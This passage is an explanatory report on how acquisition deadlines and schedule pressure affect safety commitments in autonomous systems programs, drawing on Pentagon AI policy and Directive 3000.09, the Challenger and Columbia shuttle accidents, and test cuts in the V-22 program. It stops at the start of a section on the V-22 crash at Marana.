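# Acquisition deadlines and safety commitments in fast-fielded autonomous systems

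## Deadlines, safety commitments and schedule pressure

Autonomous systems are machines that carry out a task, such as driving a car or finding a target, without a person directing each step. The armed forces and companies that buy or build them usually publish safety commitments, which are promises about how they will test a system, supervise it or limit its use. A commitment may be a broad principle, for instance that a system will be reliable, or a specific rule, for instance that three senior officials must approve a weapon before troops receive it. The same organizations also work to acquisition deadlines, which are dates a buyer sets for a supplier to deliver a system, for users to have it in the field, or for a contract for it to be in place.

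Meeting safety commitments takes time that a deadline may not allow, because tests take time and fixing the problems they reveal takes more. Schedule pressure is the influence on people's decisions of a date they expect to have to meet. It is hard to establish because almost every program has a deadline, so the fact that one was close when something went wrong proves little. Messages, testimony or meeting records are better evidence if they show that people chose differently because of the date. Haste is not a fault in itself, since fielding a defensive weapon two years late leaves people without its protection for that time.

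### Who sets the date

Presidents set some of these deadlines. In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump gave defense and intelligence chiefs 120 days to update their purchasing processes so that staff would get the most advanced AI models quickly. He also gave the defense secretary 90 days to update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons.

A defense secretary can also set deadlines. On September 30, 2026, Pete Hegseth announced a plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a single headquarters for the military's scattered drone efforts. Two months later, the officials running the project sent out a one-page memo with dates, which Vincent (2026) obtained for *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The command is to reach initial operational capability, the point at which it can first do its job in a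 limited form, by October 1, 2027. Talks with Congress are due by December 31, 2026, and the nomination of a commander by January 7. A new command of this kind needs a law, but under the memo, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not pass one. Delegating existing powers may be lawful, but the planners still treated the date as fixed and the legal route to it as adjustable. Some programs treat a test as adjustable in the same way.

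Congress sets some deadlines by law, such as the five-year limit on the middle tier of acquisition, a US defense purchasing route for rapid prototyping or rapid fielding. A company sets a deadline when it promises a product to customers or investors. A company that builds vehicles for its own fleet is both buyer and supplier, so no outside customer can object to early delivery or approve a delay.

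Who set the deadline matters because that person can usually move it. A program manager cannot postpone a president's deadline. When work runs late, the manager will probably look for something else to change, and can often change the test plan.

### The Pentagon's commitments on military AI

The US Defense Department adopted five ethical principles for AI on February 21, 2020, covering both combat and noncombat uses. The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, had spent 15 months drafting them, according to the department's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*. Under the "responsible" principle, staff will use "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain answerable for the AI they develop, deploy and use. "Equitable" means taking deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias. "Traceable" means that the relevant staff understand the technology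 and can audit its data sources, methods and documentation. "Reliable" AI has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout its service life. "Governable" AI can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and the department can switch it off if it does not behave as intended.

According to a summary by ANSI (2019), the American standards body, the board's 2019 draft said the department would take steps to "avoid" unintended bias that would inadvertently harm people. The adopted version says "minimize" and drops the reference to harm, so it sets a weaker goal but covers more kinds of bias. Neither version contains a number, a deadline or a pass mark, and the same is true of the other four principles.

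The Associated Press' *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020) reported that the department adopted the principles while preparing to accelerate its use of AI on the battlefield. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's AI center, saw no conflict between the two and argued that the nation that successfully put AI principles into practice would lead in AI for many years.

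Directive 3000.09 is more binding, but it covers only weapons. The Pentagon first issued it in 2012 and reissued it on January 25, 2023, as *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023). It defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets with no further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The directive does not cover cyber tools, mines or unarmed vehicles, including drone boats that carry no weapons. The 2023 version also incorporates the five principles of 2020 and assigns several officials to turn them into "concrete, testable requirements."

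The directive's best-known commitment is that designers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." This does not require a person to approve each shot. The directive also does not define "appropriate", as Liang (2026) points out in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The vagueness is deliberate. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) recounts that US diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the right level of judgment changes with the environment in which a weapon operates. That is a reasonable military argument, since a missile defense crew has seconds and a drone operator may have an hour, but a standard this vague gives outsiders very little to check.

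On testing the directive is firmer. Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must go through "rigorous" checks of hardware and software and "realistic" developmental and operational testing, whatever purchasing route the program follows. Operational testing means testing under realistic conditions by the kind of people who will use the system. Testers must look for emergent behavior that nobody anticipated, and once the first round of operational testing is over, later changes to the system need tests of their own to show that they have not degraded critical safety features. The text sets no minimum number of trials and no minimum length. Those figures sit one level down, in each program's test plan. For major programs, and others on its oversight list, the Pentagon test office must approve the operational plan. (Its full name is the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation,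 and it works independently of the program offices.)

Certain autonomous weapons must also pass two senior reviews. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve a weapon before formal development begins. For the second review, before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research. The officials must then verify, among other things, that demonstrations have shown operators exercising appropriate judgment, that testing has assessed performance under realistic conditions, that engineers can reprogram the system fast enough to correct unintended behavior, and that lawyers have completed their review.

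Several kinds of weapon are exempt from that review, including semi-autonomous weapons and some supervised systems that defend bases, ships or unmanned vehicles against equipment rather than people. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on how they are intended to be used. Just Security notes that some weapons are technically able to operate autonomously and are semi-autonomous only because doctrine and policy restrict their use. A program short of time can therefore lawfully avoid the review by fielding the weapon without any mode intended for autonomous use. Program staff should document that choice, and commanders need specific approval if they later want to use the weapon autonomously in ways the exemptions don't cover.

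Any of the reviewing officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the directive's senior review "in cases of urgent military need". The glossary does not define that phrase, so its meaning depends on the officials who ask and the deputy secretary, who decides. The duty to test and the rule on human judgment still apply after a waiver. However, senior officials use the review to verify the testing, so a waiver leaves fewer people to check that a program has completed the required tests.

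### Four fates of a commitment

By the deadline, the organization may have kept its safety commitment, formally waived it, openly rewritten it or let it erode, and each outcome leaves different evidence.

An organization has kept a commitment if it did what it promised by the time it promised, as shown by a dated record of the act. If it promised realistic testing before fielding, the record is a test report on the version of the system that troops received, finished before they received it. A statement that the program "followed all applicable policies" cannot replace that record, because an organization could issue one in any of the four cases.

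A waiver is a recorded decision by someone with authority to set a requirement aside in a given case, and the evidence for it is a signed document that names the system. Congress has made such documents easier to find for Directive 3000.09. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, as reproduced in the legal database AGORA, requires the defense secretary to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of any waiver, giving the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. The requirement also applies to any successor directive. The notice must be unclassified, though the secretary may add a classified annex, and the section does not require the notice to be published.

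When an agency rewrites a policy openly, anyone can find the changes by comparing the published versions. The 2023 changes to the directive, for example, were public on the day they took effect. In Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons*, the defense analyst Paul Scharre pointed out that the exemption from senior review now covers automated defenses against sudden or massed attack even when the weapon and the installation it protects are in different places. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy researcher, noticed that weapons defending unmanned vehicles had also become exempt. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official in charge of the policy, called the changes "relatively minor clarifications and refinements."

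A commitment erodes when practice departs from it while it still stands on paper and no one has openly decided to change it. Proving erosion requires the text in force on a given day, evidence that practice differed that day, and confidence that no waiver existed. Outsiders can rarely rule out a waiver, so most of the solid findings of erosion come from accident boards and auditors who can demand documents. Rewriting a commitment later does not undo the erosion, so a program that skips a required test in March has eroded the commitment even if the department deletes the requirement in June.

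The four fates differ in whether somebody with authority made the decision and whether others could see it. They are not a ranking of danger, since a perfectly recorded waiver can put an unsafe weapon in the field and a pointless rule can erode without hurting anybody.

Outsiders sometimes cannot tell whether a safety commitment has been kept. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review. Horowitz confirmed in 2022 that no part of the department had triggered the complete process, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. In the autumn of 2023 a spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. Breaking Defense noted that the 2019 statement could mean either that no program had the features that call for a review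 or that the programs that did had received waivers. In the first case, the department would never have had to act on its commitment, which is different from keeping it. The notification rule should now let at least Congress distinguish between the two cases for new weapons.

### A worked illustration: five lost months

A hypothetical program has 24 months from contract to fielding. Engineers have the first 16 months to develop the system, and testers plan to run 80 test events in the last 8, at a rate of 10 a month. The program has committed to testing each of the system's eight kinds of mission in ten events on the finished system before users attempt that kind of mission.

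Development runs 5 months late and ends at month 21, but the fielding date does not change. This leaves testers 3 months, enough to complete 30 of the 80 events at their planned rate.

The slip made development 31 percent longer and testing 62.5 percent shorter. This can happen even if nobody believes that testing matters less than development, because testing comes last and every earlier delay shortens it when the end date is fixed. The time for repairs shrinks even faster. A fault found at the end of the third month of testing would have left 5 months to fix the system and test it again on the original plan, but leaves no time on the new one.

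Something must give way, and the program can choose what.

| What gives way | What happens | Fate of the commitment |
|---|---|---|
| The date | Fielding moves to month 29 and testers run all 80 events | Kept |
| The pace | Testers run 80 events in 3 months, about 27 a month, with almost no time for repairs | Kept |
| The range of uses | Testers cover three missions fully and users may not attempt the other five | Kept, while the ban holds |
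| The finished system | Testers run 50 events during months 17 to 21 on an unfinished version, then 30 on the final one | Eroded, unless someone signs for it |
| The tests, on the record | An official with authority accepts 30 events for this system | Waived |
| The rule | The program publishes a new standard of three events per mission | Rewritten |
| The tests, off the record | The system goes out after 30 events and nobody records a decision | Eroded |

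People forget the option of narrowing the uses, which fits the 2020 principles fairly well because the promise of reliability applies to "well-defined uses." It leaves the buyer with five fewer missions on the day of fielding. Testing an unfinished version is a form of concurrency, which means producing or fielding a system while its development and testing continue. The 50 early events are useful because they expose faults while engineers are still working on the system, but they cannot show how the final version behaves if the software changed afterwards.

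If the program had promised only "rigorous" and "realistic" testing, as in the directive, a manager could call 30 events rigorous, and nobody could refute the claim from that wording alone. The shortfall would be just as large, but an outsider would need the approved test plan to see it.

### How organizations depart from their own rules

The arithmetic explains the schedule pressure, but not why competent people would settle for the silent shortfall in the last row of the table when a signed waiver was available. Sociologists and organization researchers have offered three ideas that help explain this choice, and they lead to different expectations about deadlines.

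Decoupling, which the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described in 1977, is the separation of an organization's formal policies from its daily work. Organizations adopt many policies because legislators, funders or the public expect them to, and such policies often fit the work badly. To keep outside approval and still finish the work, an organization lets its practice depart from its policies and avoids inspecting the gap too closely. In a decoupled program, a deadline changes little and more time would not help, because the policy was not guiding the work even before the deadline. A sign of decoupling is a commitment that had no budget, no responsible person and no test even when the schedule was comfortable.

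Directive 3000.09 is a doubtful example of decoupling. Its senior review went unused for a decade, but that could also be because no weapon met the criteria for review. The 2023 text also added a flowchart and a permanent working group to support the reviews, which is more than a purely ceremonial policy would need.

Practical drift, by contrast, begins with people following the rule. Scott Snook, in *Friendly Fire*, defined it as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure." He developed the idea to explain an accident on April 14, 1994, when two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq and killed all 26 people aboard. Leveson, Allen and Storey describe the sequence of events in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*. Standing orders called for fighters to sweep the no-fly zone before any other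 allied aircraft entered. The helicopters flew to a town just inside the zone so often that they had an official exception, but nobody had told the fighter pilots. Inside the zone, the helicopters kept using the radio frequency and identification code meant for outside it, so they could not hear the fighters and gave the wrong reply to an electronic query. The lead fighter pilot mistook them for Iraqi aircraft on a single visual pass and fired without first reporting to the airborne commander, as the rules required him to do. Two years of inquiries found no single cause, and Snook thought everyone had behaved much as theory would predict.

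Bisbey (2014), in *Toward a Theory of Practical Drift in Teams*, describes the four stages of Snook's model. Designers first write rules for the worst case, in which every unit depends on every other. Units follow the rules and discover that they don't need most of them on ordinary days. Each unit then cuts its practice back to suit its own work, and this goes well, sometimes for years. Finally, a rare event forces the units to act together, each assuming that the others still follow the rules.

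This kind of drift can happen without a deadline, and the shootdown involved no acquisition date. If the model is right, a deadline can bring on the last stage sooner by pushing teams with separate habits into joint work before anyone has compared those habits. An investigator would then expect to find many small local adjustments and no decision to depart from the rule.

The 1994 case fits the model less well than the definition suggests. The exception to the sweep rule was official, and the operation's commander testified that staff had briefed the helicopters' use of the outside frequency as a safety measure. Those departures were closer to waivers that never reached the people whose lives depended on them, which suggests also asking who knew about any given waiver. Bisbey cautions more generally that, as of 2014, everything researchers knew about practical drift came from studying accidents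 after the fact, so nobody could say how often practice drifts without causing harm.

Normalization of deviance is the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term, from her study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, for how a group comes to accept repeated departures from expected performance. The people involved notice the departures, discuss them, find reasons to accept them and often write the reasons down. Under a deadline, the idea predicts a run of such acceptances, each justified by the uneventful outcome of the one before, because reopening the question becomes more disruptive as the date gets closer. In the invented program, the system would be fielded after 30 events and nothing would go wrong, so the schedule for the next version would allow 3 months for testing from the beginning.

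## The space shuttle accidents and the launch schedule

Vaughan's idea and much of the theory of schedule pressure that people now apply to autonomous systems come from studies of crewed spacecraft. NASA lost the shuttle *Challenger* on January 28, 1986, 73 seconds after launch, and the shuttle *Columbia* on February 1, 2003, as it returned to Earth. Seven astronauts died in each accident. Both times, investigators obtained internal documents and questioned the people involved, so there is better evidence about whether a deadline changed anyone's decision than there is for most programs.

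President Reagan appointed the first inquiry, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), usually called the Rogers Commission after its chairman. Harold Gehman, a retired admiral, led the second, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which published *Report Volume I* (2003).

### How NASA came to accept burned O-rings

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift each shuttle. The contractor Morton Thiokol built them in segments for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments, the second as a backup for the first. In 1977 Thiokol pressurized a booster case with water and found that the joint opened slightly, although its analysis had predicted it would close. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, reported that October that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable." He then wrote two memos for his branch chief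 to sign, one in 1978 and one in 1979. The Rogers Commission found no reply to either.

Neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, gas burned 0.053 inches into one of them, and nobody reported it at the top-level readiness review for the third flight.

At the end of 1982 Marshall accepted that the backup ring might not seal once the joint had opened. It moved the joint into Criticality 1, the category for parts whose failure alone could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew. NASA's written rules required such subsystems to survive a single failure, and the joint no longer met that requirement. On March 28, 1983, Michael Weeks, an official at headquarters, signed a waiver, and the next shuttle launched a week later. Two NASA managers told investigators that the waiver's purpose was to let that flight go ahead, but Weeks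 denied it.

Engineers then came to accept more damage. After a flight in February 1984 damaged two more rings, Thiokol calculated that gas could burn away at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and a ring missing 0.095 inches had held pressure in the laboratory. Marshall concluded from this margin of about 5 percent that the problem need not delay future launches. In April 1985 gas burned away 0.171 inches of a ring in a nozzle joint, nearly twice the calculated maximum, and damaged the backup ring as well. The engineers explained that the calculation assumed a ring that sealed, and this one never had. They blamed a weak leak test and raised the test pressure, and the flights continued.

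Both organizations knew that higher test pressure blew holes in the putty that shielded the rings from hot gas. Gas damaged the rings between segments only once in the first nine flights, but it did so on more than half of the missions after Marshall raised the test pressure on those joints to 200 pounds per square inch.

Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint in response to the 1985 damage. Under Marshall's own definition, this barred further flights until engineers had fixed the problem or had sufficient reason to conclude that it would not recur. Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row. He testified that he understood a constraint as an obligation to address the problem at each readiness review. NASA's rules required Marshall to report constraints to the program managers above it. Those managers apparently never heard of this one, and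 the commission found no mention of it or its waivers in any readiness briefing. Mulloy had the authority to waive the constraint, but without a record his superiors could not have known whether he was using that authority or letting the safety commitment lapse.

In December 1985 Marshall asked Thiokol to close problems that had been open for six months or more. Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, drafted the request to close the O-ring problem while he and his colleagues were still looking for a repair. When the commission's chairman asked why, Russell answered, "Because I was asked to do it."

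### The night before the *Challenger* launch

On January 27, 1986, forecasters expected the temperature at the launch site to fall to about 22 degrees Fahrenheit overnight. In the coldest launch so far, a year earlier, the O-rings had been at 53 degrees, and hot gas had blown past two of the primary rings between segments. Thiokol had since tested how well the rubber stayed in contact with metal that moved away from it. At 100 degrees the ring stayed in contact. At 75 degrees it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50 degrees it had not regained contact when the test ended after ten minutes. Thiokol fully trusted the backup ring to seal only in the first 0.17 seconds after ignition.

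That evening Thiokol's engineers in Utah spoke by telephone with Marshall managers in Alabama and Florida, in a conference the Rogers Commission later reconstructed from testimony. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching with the rings below 53 degrees. Marshall managers objected that gas had also passed a ring on a launch at 75 degrees. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy reportedly asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. He told the commission that he might have used some of those words, and said he meant that Thiokol was inventing a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one.

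Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then decided, and at about 11 p.m. Thiokol returned to the call and recommended launching. Lund later explained that Marshall had always made Thiokol prove that a booster was ready, but that night he and his colleagues had ended up trying to prove that it would fail, and could not. The commission concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed itself, at Marshall's urging, "in order to accommodate a major customer."

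A smaller argument that night was about an existing temperature limit. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, understood that the motor was qualified only for temperatures between 40 and 90 degrees. Mulloy replied that the 40-degree limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55 degrees. McDonald called this interpretation asinine because that much propellant would barely cool even after several hours at 100 below zero. Neither man proposed waiving the limit, but they disagreed completely about what it was meant to protect.

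Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, decided not to report the dispute to his own superiors. The launch director testified that he would have stopped the launch if he had known about it. The O-rings were at about 31 degrees Fahrenheit when *Challenger* took off.

The evidence supported the engineers more strongly than they were able to show. The managers had looked only at flights with damaged O-rings and found no pattern by temperature. The commission added the undamaged flights, a comparison nobody at NASA or Thiokol had made, and found damage on all four launches at 63°F or below but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above.

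### The flight rate

NASA had originally planned up to 60 shuttle flights a year, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO). By 1985 its goal was to reach 24 a year by 1990. It flew nine missions in 1985 and scheduled 15 for 1986. The Rogers Commission concluded that nine had already strained the program and that NASA would probably not have managed 15. Of the roughly 300 parts that *Challenger* needed, technicians took 45 from other shuttles. Many contract employees worked 72 hours a week or longer, and on January 6, 1986, fatigue contributed to a serious loss of liquid oxygen less than five minutes before a scheduled launch. *The Nation* (Los Angeles Times, 1986) reported that after the accident the National Research Council put the reasonable maximum for four shuttles at 13 flights a year.

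The commission could trace the effect of the flight rate on safety information in one case. NASA held *Challenger*'s top-level readiness review on January 15, while the previous shuttle was still in orbit. Four days later, inspectors found burned O-rings in that shuttle's boosters. The flights were so close together that the formal review could miss this damage without anyone being reckless.

The commission was more cautious about linking the schedule to the launch decision itself. It took sworn statements from everyone involved and found no evidence that anyone outside NASA had pressed for a launch, despite rumors about a link-up with the crew during the State of the Union address. It wrote that the need to meet customers' dates "may occasionally have obscured engineering concerns." Its findings on the decision to launch cover poor communication, the waived constraints and Thiokol's wish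 to please its customer, but do not mention the flight rate.

### How foam strikes became routine

*Columbia* had a different fault with a similar history. Foam insulated the shuttle's external fuel tank, and NASA specified that no debris should come off the critical part of the tank during launch. Debris damaged *Columbia* on the first shuttle flight, in 1981, and NASA had to replace more than 300 heat-shield tiles. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later found evidence of foam loss on 65 of the 79 flights with available pictures.

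NASA kept the specification and changed how it classified the damage. Originally, foam loss counted as an in-flight anomaly, a problem that a designated office had to resolve or prove harmless before the next launch. In 1983 a 19-by-12-inch piece came off the left bipod ramp, a wedge of foam where the shuttle joined the tank. Managers closed that anomaly because technicians had repaired the tiles, but the paperwork did not address why the foam had come off. By 1990 NASA was calling foam damage a "turnaround" issue, meaning maintenance between flights. In 1992, for the first time, it launched a shuttle while a foam anomaly from the previous flight was still open. Later that year two offices closed the same incident with contradictory findings. One called it an "accepted risk", which acknowledges a danger, and the other said it was not a safety issue.

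On October 7, 2002, another large piece of the ramp came off and gouged a booster. NASA's photo analysts recommended classifying the loss as an anomaly, as NASA had done with every earlier loss it had noticed from that spot. At a meeting chaired by Ron Dittemore, the shuttle program manager, NASA rejected the recommendation and instead assigned the tank project an "action", with a report on the cause due on December 5, although the next shuttle was scheduled to launch on November 10. The due date then slipped until after *Columbia*'s flight.

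On October 31, managers formally accepted the case for flying. The briefing stated that the ramp's design had not changed, which was false, and that no foam loss had yet done dangerous damage. NASA's headquarters safety office estimated a 99 percent chance that foam would not come off the same area again. The board counted foam loss from the left ramp on about one flight in ten. NASA's rules required readiness reviews to cover open anomalies but not open actions, such as the one for the October strike, so the papers for *Columbia*'s review do not discuss that strike.

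### The Node 2 date

NASA had fixed February 19, 2004, as the launch date for Node 2, a connecting module that would complete the core of the American part of the International Space Station. The station was over budget and behind schedule, and the board described the program as on probation with the White House and Congress, so the date became a test of whether NASA could keep a promise. By late summer 2002, earlier flights had slipped but the Node 2 date had not changed, so NASA needed to launch ten shuttles in less than 16 months. Headquarters gave employees a screen saver that counted down to the date.

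According to Cowing's *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report* (2003), NASA administrator Sean O'Keefe constantly mentioned the milestone, though Cowing places it in March 2004.

The clearest link between the Node 2 date and a safety decision is NASA's response to the October 2002 foam strike. If NASA had held the next shuttle beyond early December to investigate, the station crew would have exceeded its 180-day limit in orbit and NASA would have missed the Node 2 date. The board wrote that the need to keep this schedule "appears to have influenced" the decision to treat the strike as less than an anomaly. It also thought that managers had become used to foam over the years, and it did not try to estimate how much each reason contributed.

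Once managers regarded foam damage as a "turnaround" issue, to be handled as maintenance between flights, they measured its effect by how long repairs would take before the next launch. During *Columbia*'s flight, they worried about the foam strike partly because it might delay later missions.

### Why nobody photographed the wing

A piece of foam hit *Columbia*'s left wing about 82 seconds after launch on January 16, 2003. Analysts noticed the strike on film the next day. Over the following days engineers made three requests for pictures of the wing in orbit, which the Defense Department could have taken.

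None of the requests reached the mission's managers through the formal chain of command. Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, asked colleagues who had a requirement for the pictures, and ended the effort on January 22 when nobody she asked claimed one. The engineers were in much the same position as Thiokol's in 1986, because they needed the pictures to show damage but had to show a need before they could get them. The board concluded that management's belief that foam could not hurt the shuttle, and the need to stay on schedule, had outweighed the engineers' concerns. Managers also assumed that nothing could be done for the crew, which the board disputed by describing a possible rescue and repair plan.

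NASA had handled a similar strike differently in 1988. On the second day of an *Atlantis* flight, Mission Control asked the crew to inspect the damage with a camera on the shuttle's robotic arm. The commander said it looked as if someone had fired a shotgun at the shuttle. *Columbia* carried no such arm in 2003, which made pictures from outside sources more important.

### What managers and workers told the board

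Gehman said that managers, "to a person", denied any schedule pressure, while the workers all described a lot of it. Both groups may have been sincere. According to Cowing, who quotes Gehman, NASA teams would keep working toward a launch date even when many doubted it, until program managers granted some "schedule relief." Managers who knew the date could slip may not have felt it as pressure, while workers lower down had to act as though it would hold. But managers also had an obvious reason to deny any pressure after the accident, and the countdown on employees' screens is hard to reconcile with their account.

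The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Executive Summary* gives the foam strike as the physical cause of the accident. It lists schedule pressures among several organizational causes, along with compromises in the shuttle's original design, years of tight budgets and the habit of treating an experimental vehicle as operational. The board wrote in one place that the Node 2 goal "encouraged" managers to keep flying after the October foam strike, and elsewhere only that it appeared to have influenced them. It did not establish that managers would have grounded the shuttle without the Node 2 date. The board called deadlines an important management tool and asked NASA to check regularly whether the risk of meeting them was acceptable.

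At a hearing less than two weeks after the report came out, House Committee on Science chairman Sherwood Boehlert made the same complaint. He worried that NASA might already be rushing to meet unrealistic dates for its return to flight (*The Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report*, hearing published 2004).

### Did managers knowingly trade safety for schedule?

Vaughan began her research on *Challenger* by looking for misconduct in the form of broken rules, but arrived at a more complicated explanation, according to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. She published that explanation in 1996 as *The Challenger Launch Decision* and later extended the argument to *Columbia* in a chapter of *NASA Cultures*.

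Her argument starts with the shuttle's experimental character. Something unexpected went wrong on every flight, so an anomaly alone did not cause alarm. Once engineers had calculated a safety margin for the first damage and accepted that damage, they judged the next case more by that precedent than by the original design, which had allowed no damage. The warnings were also easy to misread. A clean flight often followed a bad one, so engineers thought they had fixed the problem. Some incidents seemed too unusual to happen again, and others happened so often that they seemed normal. Official risk categories eventually reflected the belief that the damage was tolerable.

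Diane Vaughan treats the launch schedule as part of what she calls a culture of production, in which efficiency, deadlines and obedience to procedure had become normal expectations. NASA still stopped flights for an obvious danger, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine, but not for a long study of a problem that the shuttle seemed to be surviving. Because staff had followed the procedures, they believed they had done all that safety required, even though terms such as "acceptable" now covered damage that the designers had ruled out. Reports also lost detail as they moved up to senior managers. After the cold launch of January 1985, an 18-page analysis that warned about low temperature was reduced to a single chart for the top-level review, and the chart did not mention temperature.

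The rival view is that managers understood the danger and put the schedule first. The Rogers Commission came close to this view when it found that Marshall's waivers appeared to have been "at the expense of flight safety". *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, summarizes the commission's conclusion as that managers knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. Only if they knew did they knowingly trade safety for schedule. The best evidence that they did is the 1983 waiver, if its purpose was to release the next flight, along with Mulloy's remark about April and the pressure on Thiokol to reverse its advice. Marshall's failure to report the launch constraint also counts against the claim that everyone followed the rules.

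Other evidence fits Vaughan's account better. Mulloy imposed the launch constraint himself, an odd step for someone trying to hide the problem. Hardy refused to launch if Thiokol objected. Even Boisjoly, the most determined opponent of the *Challenger* launch, testified that he had been comfortable with continuing to fly in normal temperatures. Managers also passed over the first burned O-ring in March 1982, several months before NASA began to accelerate the launch schedule. The flight rate therefore cannot have started the process, though it probably made the process harder to stop.

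Vaughan's account is therefore more convincing for the years in which NASA came to accept O-ring damage than for the night before *Challenger* launched, when managers heard an explicit recommendation to wait and argued against it. There is less sign that managers knowingly traded safety for schedule before *Columbia*, since Vaughan found no series of preflight memos raising concerns about foam like those about the O-rings. The *Columbia* board agreed with her, but this is not independent confirmation, because she worked on its staff and largely wrote the chapter of its report that compares the two accidents.

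NASA could punish or replace managers who knowingly traded safety for the schedule, but if managers no longer recognized the danger, their replacements would inherit the same precedents and probably make the same decisions. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board took this second possibility seriously. After comparing NASA with other organizations, including the Navy's submarine safety program, it recommended that an independent technical authority control the shuttle's requirements and all waivers to them, so that the people responsible for meeting the launch date could no longer decide which requirements to waive.

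## Tests cut or postponed to meet a fielding date: the V-22 and missile interceptors

The shuttle's managers accepted damage they had already seen on earlier flights. In two US weapons programs that were running late, managers instead cut or postponed tests that would reveal faults. One program developed the V-22 Osprey, a crewed aircraft that crashed during testing in April 2000, killing 19 Marines. The other developed the Ground-based Midcourse Defense system, which fires interceptors at long-range missiles in space. President George W. Bush ordered the Pentagon to start fielding missile defenses in 2004, and by 2006 officials wanted to take the first nine interceptors out of the ground to replace doubtful parts.

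### Vortex ring state

The V-22 has a large rotor at each wingtip. It takes off and lands like a helicopter with the rotors pointing up, and flies like an airplane with them tilted forward. A rotor holds an aircraft up by pushing air down. If the aircraft descends fast with little forward speed, air flows up past the rotor almost as fast as the rotor pushes it down, and the rotor loses lift, a condition called vortex ring state. The pilot's obvious reaction is to add power, but that makes it worse. To recover, the pilot has to gain forward speed, which uses up altitude.

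A helicopter in vortex ring state will probably hit the ground upright, but the V-22 can roll over because one rotor can lose lift while the other keeps it. The Panel to Review the V-22 Program, which the defense secretary appointed in December 2000, explained how an ordinary turn can start the roll. At low speed, the pilot turns the aircraft by tilting one rotor back and the other forward. When the aircraft is already close to vortex ring state, this can push the inner rotor into it but not the outer one. Attempts by the pilot or the stabilizing software to correct the roll can then make it worse.

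The program's safety engineers had listed loss of lift as a hazard in 1995, but did not mention a roll. They rated the hazard potentially catastrophic but remote, and gave training as the safeguard.

### From 103 test conditions to 33

Development test flights of the V-22 began in February 1997 and immediately fell behind schedule, according to GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2001). The aircraft needed modifications and a lot of unplanned maintenance. The Pentagon nevertheless authorized low-rate production that April, so Bell and Boeing were building aircraft for the Marines while test pilots were still learning how the design flew.

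Managers restructured the V-22's flight tests many times to recover time and money. The flying-qualities tests, which included vortex ring state, originally had 103 conditions at various descent rates, speeds and weights. Managers cut these to 49, and pilots flew only 33, or 32 percent of the original number. The 16 planned conditions that nobody flew were at high weights and at speeds of 0, 40 and 80 knots. GAO's briefing gives "cost and schedule recovery" as the reason for the cut without separating the two, so the budget may have mattered as much as the date.

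GAO also described a reason unrelated to dates for managers across the Pentagon to put off the hardest tests, because a program can lose its funding if it fails one. The review panel similarly complained that testing had become "largely a report card" for possible cutbacks or cancellations. A manager who is running late and also fears a bad result may record only one of these reasons for dropping a test.

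Before the crash, test pilots tried some fast descents to check a warning in the draft flight manual against sinking faster than 800 feet per minute at 40 knots or less. They flew ten test points below 40 knots, seven of them faster than 800 feet per minute and the fastest at 1,700. The operational test team assured the Naval Air Systems Command that it could work within the limit, and the command decided not to explore what happened beyond it. This was defensible as long as every pilot stayed within the limit.

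### The crash at Marana

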